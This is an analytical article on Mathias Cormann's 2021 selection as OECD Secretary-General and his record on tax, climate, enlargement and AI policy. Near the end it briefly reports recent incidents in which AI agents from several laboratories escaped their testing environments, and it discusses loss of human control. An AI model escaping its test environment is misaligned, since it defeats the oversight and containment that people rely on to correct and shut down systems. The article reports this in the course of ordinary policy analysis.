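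It was unclear whether Cormann would return to his old views on climate once he had the job. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at Pennsylvania State University, thought the conversion was just talk and called him a "climate inactivist". The Conversation's *Genuine about climate action, Mr Cormann* started from the rule that past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour, and noted that just after winning he was already warning about the effects of carbon tariffs on trade. It also compared the new post to running a government department under new political masters. Having changed his position to suit the member governments that chose him, Cormann might well keep it while they employed him. His record was a better guide to what he would do when members disagreed or when nobody was pressing him.

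In Greenpeace Australia Pacific's *Charities urge global ambassadors to reject Mathias Cormann's OECD bid*, Kelly O'Shanassy of the Australian Conservation Foundation predicted that the next Secretary-General would have "a significant influence" on how the world tackles climate change. Friends of the Earth gave the example of the OECD rules on export credits, which limit the public money that members can put into fossil fuel projects abroad.

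The example is less helpful than it looks, because members tightened those rules in 2015 to restrict finance for coal plants at the urging of the Obama administration, over Australia's opposition. A Secretary-General mostly controls the Secretariat's priorities and his own public statements. Gurría had urged governments to put "a big fat price on carbon", and campaigners could reasonably expect to lose that advocacy under Cormann. But the more tightly members control the organisation, the less a Secretary-General's views matter, so the campaigners' case against Cormann's record depended on the office having considerable influence.

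### The unions

Trade unions objected on wider grounds. Burke (2021), in *The UK must not support hard-right climate-denying Aussie for OECD boss*, reported that Frances O'Grady, head of Britain's Trades Union Congress, had urged the British government not to vote for Cormann, citing his defence of mining interests and support for an anti-union agenda. (This Tony Burke was an official of the British union Unite, not the Australian Labor politician.) The title's "climate-denying" was wrong, at least about the science. As the Nordic Labour Journal's *No Swedish OECD head* put it, Cormann was sceptical of measures to cut emissions but did not dispute the science as such.

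When four candidates remained, Cotton, Hoffman, Edwards, Sharan Burrow and two other leaders of international union federations published a joint statement. *Crossroads for the OECD* accused the government he had served in of attacking wages and workers' rights and of changing taxes to favour the wealthy. Cormann probably expected such criticism after his 2019 remark about flexible wages. Burrow also signed the Greenpeace letter.

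The letter from Friends of the Earth also cited Cormann's language. He had called a political opponent a "girlie man" in 2014 and the Black Lives Matter protests of June 2020 "self-indulgent". The letter did not mention that the second remark was about holding mass gatherings during a pandemic.

Neither the unions nor the campaigners had a vote. TUAC, the unions' official advisory committee at the OECD, quickly accepted the result and said in *New OECD leadership in times of crisis calls for constructive dialogue* (2021) that it looked forward to working with Cormann.

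### The last week

According to the OECD's timeline, Sharrock's consultations ended on Monday 8 March. They had not produced a clear winner. Bloomberg's *Australia's Cormann wins race to head OECD* (2021) quotes people familiar with the talks as saying the race between Cormann and Malmström was still "50-50" on Thursday evening, though an exact tie among the 37 member countries would have required at least one to be undecided.

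On Friday 12 March Sharrock polled the members and told them that Cormann had the most support. Cormann announced this himself the same day. On Monday 15 March the Council appointed him for five years from 1 June, and the OECD (2021) noted that he would be its first Secretary-General from the Asia-Pacific.

No vote count appears to be public. The OECD's announcement gives none, although the organisation published the chair's reports on its website during the process. Reuters' *Australia's Cormann to lead OECD, climate activists dismayed* (2021) described a narrow win, which fits the account of Thursday's deadlock, but it gave no figures either. The decision was still formally made by consensus, so Malmström's supporters could have blocked Cormann's appointment on the Monday, but they did not.

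### Why he won

Malmström had looked like the favourite. She had been the EU's trade commissioner, no European had led the OECD since 1996, and no woman had ever led it. Reuters reported that she went into the final vote with broad support from most European countries.

The Nordic Labour Journal counted 27 OECD members in Europe, which leaves ten elsewhere. If every country chose one of the two finalists, Cormann needed the support of 19. Even if all ten non-European members backed him, at least nine European governments, a third of those in Europe, must have done so too. That is compatible with what Reuters wrote about Malmström, but it means she lost because too many European governments chose Cormann.

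Coming from the Asia-Pacific cannot have been enough for Cormann to win. It probably helped with Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, and CSIS argued that China's trade restrictions on Australia won him sympathy in Canada and the United States. It is less obvious why his region would persuade nine European governments that had been waiting 25 years for their turn.

Lobbying by his own government explains more of Cormann's win. Morrison campaigned for him personally, while Malmström, a Swedish Liberal, had to rely on a government of Social Democrats and Greens. CSIS suggested that Morrison also had a private reason to be grateful to Cormann, whose part in the 2018 leadership spill had opened the way for Morrison to become prime minister. Cormann's itinerary on the Falcon also fits this explanation, though nobody knows whether the countries he visited voted for him.

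The Lowy Institute pointed out that Malmström had also repeatedly criticised corruption and governance in Hungary, Greece and Poland, and in January it doubted that Europe would unite behind her. After the vote, Vandenkendelaere (2021), a Belgian member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission in *Cecilia Malmström’s candidacy for the position of OECD Secretary-General* what active support its representatives had given her and Diamantopoulou.

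CSIS offered two further explanations, both plausible but hard to check. The first was that Cormann took a softer line than Malmström on digital tax when the United States was worried about its technology companies. That could have secured American support, but several European governments wanted the tougher line. The second was that members expected Cormann to defer to them, whereas Malmström would have been a prominent leader in Gurría's style. His expected deference could have appealed to governments of any party, since they may prefer a Secretariat that does not lecture them. It may also have reassured governments that disliked his climate record, because a deferential Secretary-General would not obstruct them.

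*Fears About ‘Foregone Conclusion’ In OECD Race With UK Pushing Australian Candidate*, Pollet's story for the news site Euractiv, cited anonymous sources close to the talks who said Britain had promised Morrison its support while its own ambassador, Sharrock, was running the selection. They complained of a lack of transparency. Sharrock's office had not replied by the time the story appeared. Meanwhile, Emily Thornberry, Labour's trade spokeswoman, was pressing Boris Johnson not to support Cormann.

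A British preference would not have been improper in itself, since the chair has to come from some member country and every member has a favourite. Sharrock had influence because he alone conducted the confidential conversations and judged which candidates had too little support to go on. Three colleagues from other countries assisted him, and the ambassadors saw a report after each round. Any government could have checked that report with its allies, so a gross misstatement would have been risky.

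The finish also suggests that the result was not fixed in advance, since a chair who was fixing it would hardly have let it depend on a poll after a tie. In the earlier rounds, however, a small bias in judging which of the middling candidates should go would have been almost impossible to detect, and it could have decided whom Cormann faced at the end. Nobody has produced evidence of such bias, but outsiders cannot rule it out because of the same secrecy that let candidates withdraw gracefully.

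## Secretary-General since 2021: record, positions on AI and reappointment

Cormann took over from Gurría on 1 June 2021 at a ceremony in Paris, while ministers from the 38 member countries met online. Costa Rica had become the 38th member a week earlier. Cormann promised to be ambitious for what the organisation could achieve "with Members, for Members" (OECD, 2021).

### An office with few powers of its own

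The OECD's founding convention lets the Secretary-General chair the ambassadors' meetings of the Council, put proposals to any OECD body and appoint the staff. He cannot commit a member to anything, and most of the standards that members adopt by consensus are recommendations, which carry political weight but no legal force. In his plan for the second term, *The Secretary-General's Strategic Orientations for 2027–30* (OECD, 2026), Cormann described the Secretariat as an "honest broker" that serves "Member-defined priorities".

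A broker can still have considerable influence by choosing which proposal to draft first, what evidence to put before the committees and when to press for a compromise. But this influence leaves little public record, and a Secretary-General can easily get credit or blame that belongs to governments.

Cormann's control is greatest over how the organisation runs. According to the OECD's *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026), a summary he issued himself, he halved the cost of communications, which saves €9.7 million a year, and made all OECD publications free to read. He also reformed staff pensions, a change estimated to save €253 million over thirty years, or about €8.4 million a year. The consultants KPMG reviewed the central services and found the organisation well managed. Even in this area, he worked "in partnership with Members", who control the budget.

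### The global minimum tax

Multinational companies can cut their tax bills by reporting profits in countries with low rates. The OECD's response had two pillars. The first, aimed mainly at digital companies, would let countries where the largest companies have customers tax a share of those companies' profits, even if the companies have no office there. The second was a minimum tax of 15% in every country where a large multinational operates.

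Cormann inherited both. The Secretariat had published detailed blueprints in October 2020, and International Tax Review's *Incoming OECD secretary-general to face higher tax policy pressures* expected him to manage the final months of talks among about 139 countries. The biggest obstacle had also begun to ease before he arrived. The new Biden administration dropped a demand that would have made the first pillar optional for American companies, and in May 2021 it proposed a minimum rate of at least 15%. The G7 finance ministers endorsed that rate on 5 June, four days after Cormann started.

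On 1 July, 130 countries signed up to the tax deal, and by 8 October there were 136. Ireland, Hungary and Estonia were among those that joined late, and their agreement mattered because the European Union needs unanimity to pass tax laws. Cormann's staff brokered the talks in those last months, and he deserves some credit, since people would certainly have blamed him if the talks had collapsed. But finance ministers made the concessions, and he started with Gurría's design and an American government that favoured a deal.

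Suppose a French group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays €5 million there, and the minimum is €15 million, so the top-up is €10 million. The low-tax country can collect that money itself if it has a top-up tax of its own. If it does not, France collects it, and if France did not, other countries where the group operates could. The low-tax country therefore has little reason to stay at 5%, because somebody else will take what it gives up. (The real calculation first allows a deduction for payroll and physical assets, and the tax applies only to groups with revenue of at least €750 million.)

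Donald Trump rejected the deal on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied these rules to American companies. In June the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the parts that let other countries collect the top-up tax, and Congress dropped the proposed retaliatory tax. The Inclusive Framework, the OECD-run forum of about 150 countries and territories that negotiates the tax rules, adopted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026.

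If the group in the example were American, the low-tax country could still collect the €10 million with its own top-up tax, but no other foreign country could. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it applies to those profits combined. An American group that earned €100 million taxed at 5% and another €100 million taxed at 25% would have paid 15% on average, so it would normally owe nothing more at home. The French group would still owe €10 million on the profits taxed at 5%.

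International Tax Review quoted the Estonian finance minister's complaint, "We did not expect to carve out big economies from the minimum tax system". The complaint is reasonable, but a neutral mediator could hardly refuse a deal that the G7 had already struck, and American retaliation might have ended the minimum tax.

The first pillar has done worse because the treaty it needed never opened for signature. Cormann had campaigned in 2020 on reaching an agreement to tax digital companies, and in May 2026 he was still proposing to "build a constructive dialogue" on the subject.

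### Climate

When Cormann won the job, Jennifer Morgan of Greenpeace told International Tax Review that she had "little confidence" in his ability to make the OECD a leader on climate. His main response has been the Inclusive Forum on Carbon Mitigation Approaches (IFCMA), which started work in February 2023. Within months of taking office he proposed a worldwide forum on carbon prices, modelled on the tax talks, so this initiative is closer to being his own, although members had to agree to it and pay for it.

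A carbon tax puts a visible price on emissions. Regulations and subsidies can also cut emissions, but the amount and the cost are harder to measure. The forum catalogues countries' policies and is working on methods to estimate the policies' effects and to calculate the carbon content of goods such as steel. Governments need such figures when one wants to put a carbon tariff on another's exports. Cormann had been warning about those tariffs since his selection.

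The forum also suits governments that want credit for climate policy without a carbon price, as Cormann's government did in Australia. It does not oblige anyone to cut emissions. In the climate chapter of his plans for 2027–30, Cormann wrote that countries must raise their ambition and that the goal is net zero by 2050, but he did not mention carbon pricing by name. Gurría had repeatedly demanded it. The OECD's analysts still measure carbon prices, so the change is mostly in what the Secretary-General advocates.

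Governments, rather than Cormann, set the export credit rules that the campaigners cited as an example. In October 2021 those governments stopped supporting coal plants without carbon capture, but in late 2024 they failed to agree on similar limits for oil and gas.

In its statement on his reappointment, *OECD* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry said it was "very pleased" that climate change was among the organisation's priorities. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a diplomatic congratulation and concerns priorities rather than emissions. The campaigners were largely right that he would be a quieter advocate of carbon pricing, but wrong if they expected him to shut down the OECD's climate work. Nobody has yet shown that the forum has led a country to cut emissions more than it would have anyway.

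### Enlargement and Ukraine

In January 2022 the Council opened membership talks with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania, and in 2024 it added Indonesia and Thailand. Candidates have to bring their laws and policies into line with OECD standards, committee by committee, and every member has to accept the result. The process is slow, and the OECD had 38 members both when Cormann took office and when members renewed his mandate in 2025. He now also hopes African countries will apply.

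The Council ended Russia's long-stalled application the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. Ukraine asked to join that year, and the OECD has since opened an office in Kyiv, set up a programme to support reforms and begun an initial dialogue on accession. Members took the political decisions, but the programme and the office are the sort of practical work the Secretariat can run well.

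### The OECD's work on AI

The OECD's AI Principles also predate Cormann. Members adopted them in 2019 as a recommendation calling for AI that respects human rights and is transparent, secure and accountable. In May 2024 they revised the text to provide, among other changes, that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. As of February 2026, 50 countries adhered to the principles. The EU's AI Act also draws on the OECD's definition of an AI system.

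In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France had launched in 2020 and whose secretariat the OECD already hosted. The merger brought non-members such as India into the OECD's AI work on an equal footing with OECD members. The merged partnership had 44 member countries at first and reached 46 in February 2026, when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined.

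The third step was a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, a set of voluntary commitments for AI developers that the G7 agreed in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. A year later, 25 organisations in nine countries had done so. The common questions make companies easier to compare, but companies describe their own conduct, and any with something to hide can choose not to take part. In a statement from the co-chairs, GPAI (2026) listed wider participation in the framework among its members' priorities, along with more analysis of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

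The G7 asked for the framework, and governments agreed to the merger and the new principles. Cormann's staff did much of the drafting and all of the hosting. Cormann himself probably contributed most to the merger, which reduced the number of bodies competing to do the same job, but the public record does not show who first proposed it.

### What Cormann says about AI

Cormann himself has fairly consistently called for adopting AI quickly and managing the risks. In a December 2024 speech in Belgrade, he listed the risks as ethics, jobs, security, privacy, weak competition and energy use (OECD, 2024).

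Cormann told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that AI could add up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth across OECD and G20 countries for a decade (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026). The estimate is large and assumes strong adoption. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has summarised the OECD's view more cautiously, saying that the effect should be positive but its size is hard to predict.

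He also said that 27% of employment is in the occupations at highest risk of automation, and that media reports of AI incidents and hazards rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025. The first figure measures exposure to automation, not expected job losses. The second depends partly on how much journalists write about AI, and they wrote considerably more about it in 2025 than in 2022.

Later the same day, he went further on a panel about AI safety. According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he said that "occasionally we should slow down" and even pause, to test and audit systems and share information, though he acknowledged that this was "not always popular with everyone". His top priority was a common system for reporting failures and near misses, with no penalties for companies that reported in good faith.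 The system might grow into an international centre that passes alerts between governments and laboratories.

This is a sensible idea, and aviation has worked in a similar way for decades. But Cormann did not say who would decide on a pause or what would trigger one. Without clear rules on both, a company that stops to test may lose ground to competitors that do not stop.

In September, he argued in Euronews' *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation, with fiscal dividend within reach* (2026) that AI could raise productivity, wages and living standards, but only if Europe moved quickly to support its adoption. He had made a similar call for faster adoption in his *G7 France* article for the Évian summit. This does not strictly contradict what he said in New Delhi, since a government can encourage firms to use existing tools while asking developers to test new ones for longer. It does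 show that he prefers to emphasise adoption when addressing European finance ministries.

In the same Euronews article, Cormann wrote that OECD research had so far found no evidence that AI was reducing total employment, and that vacancies had risen in the sectors that use it most. He thought AI had played only a limited part in young people's difficulties in finding work. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported these remarks in *Генсек ОЭСР рассказал об эффектах от внедрения ИИ* (2026).

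Other evidence from Europe was similar. Free Malaysia Today's *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB* (2026) described a comparison of 3,500 firms by European Central Bank economists. They found no overall difference in job creation or cuts between firms that used AI and those that did not, though frequent users were 4% more likely to hire.

That is only limited reassurance, because growing firms may be the ones that adopt new technology, and a comparison between firms can miss jobs that disappear at their competitors. Adoption was also still low. OECD figures cited in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) show that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. With four in five firms not using it, total employment could hardly have moved much yet. Cormann was right about the data so far, but they are little guide to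 what happens if Europe takes his advice. The ECB economists themselves warned that the future impact was uncertain.

Cormann has said much less about loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer stop or correct an advanced AI system. In his May 2026 orientations he wrote about managing AI's "risks and disruptions" and discussed skills, cybersecurity, supply chains and statistics, but he did not discuss loss of control there, in the Belgrade speech or in the New Delhi keynote. At the safety panel, the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised "loss of human control altogether" in his introduction. Cormann spoke soon afterwards, and his call for pauses and incident reports would be relevant to the problem, but he did not name it.

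Others connected to the OECD have come closer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on its AI site, describes a survey in which the OECD asked experts at what point the risks from advanced systems would call for extra safeguards. Writing in their own names on the same site in December 2026, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé began with recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. They argued that governments should limit how far harm can spread even when they cannot estimate its probability.

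Cormann wrote his orientations before those incidents became public, which partly excuses his not mentioning loss of control. A broker may also avoid a subject on which his members disagree. But the members had agreed in 2024 that people should be able to override and shut down dangerous systems, so he could have raised the subject without going beyond their agreed position.

### A second term

On 25 July 2025, the Council reappointed Cormann to a second and final five-year term, starting on 1 June 2026. The Dean of Ambassadors had consulted the members for two months. In the OECD announcement, she said the consensus decision showed "strong and broad-based confidence" in him.

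The members only had to decide whether to keep Cormann, which was easier than choosing between rival candidates, as they had to in 2021. Neither the OECD nor France reported any dissent, though they would probably not have publicised it.

Even so, no government vetoed Cormann's reappointment. The Trump administration had rejected the tax deal that January, and the G7 had granted it an exemption in June, during the consultations. France wanted fair taxation, climate action and global governance of AI. Both governments accepted another five years of Cormann, which suggests that he had avoided making enemies on the subjects where they disagreed most.

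Cormann's main priorities for 2027–30 are productivity and competitiveness, and cutting red tape is a main way he plans to improve them. On trade, he wants to support reform of the World Trade Organization and help countries diversify their sources of critical minerals. The OECD would measure AI literacy through PISA, its international tests of 15-year-olds, and track how AI's abilities compare with people's. He also plans to complete the current membership talks and review the staff strategy in 2027.

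Members still have to approve the OECD's work programme and budget. Cormann proposed that by 2030 people should judge the organisation by "the quality of the policies our Members have been able to agree on" and by improvements in living standards. Taxing digital companies will be a hard test, because members were already failing to agree on it before he arrived.
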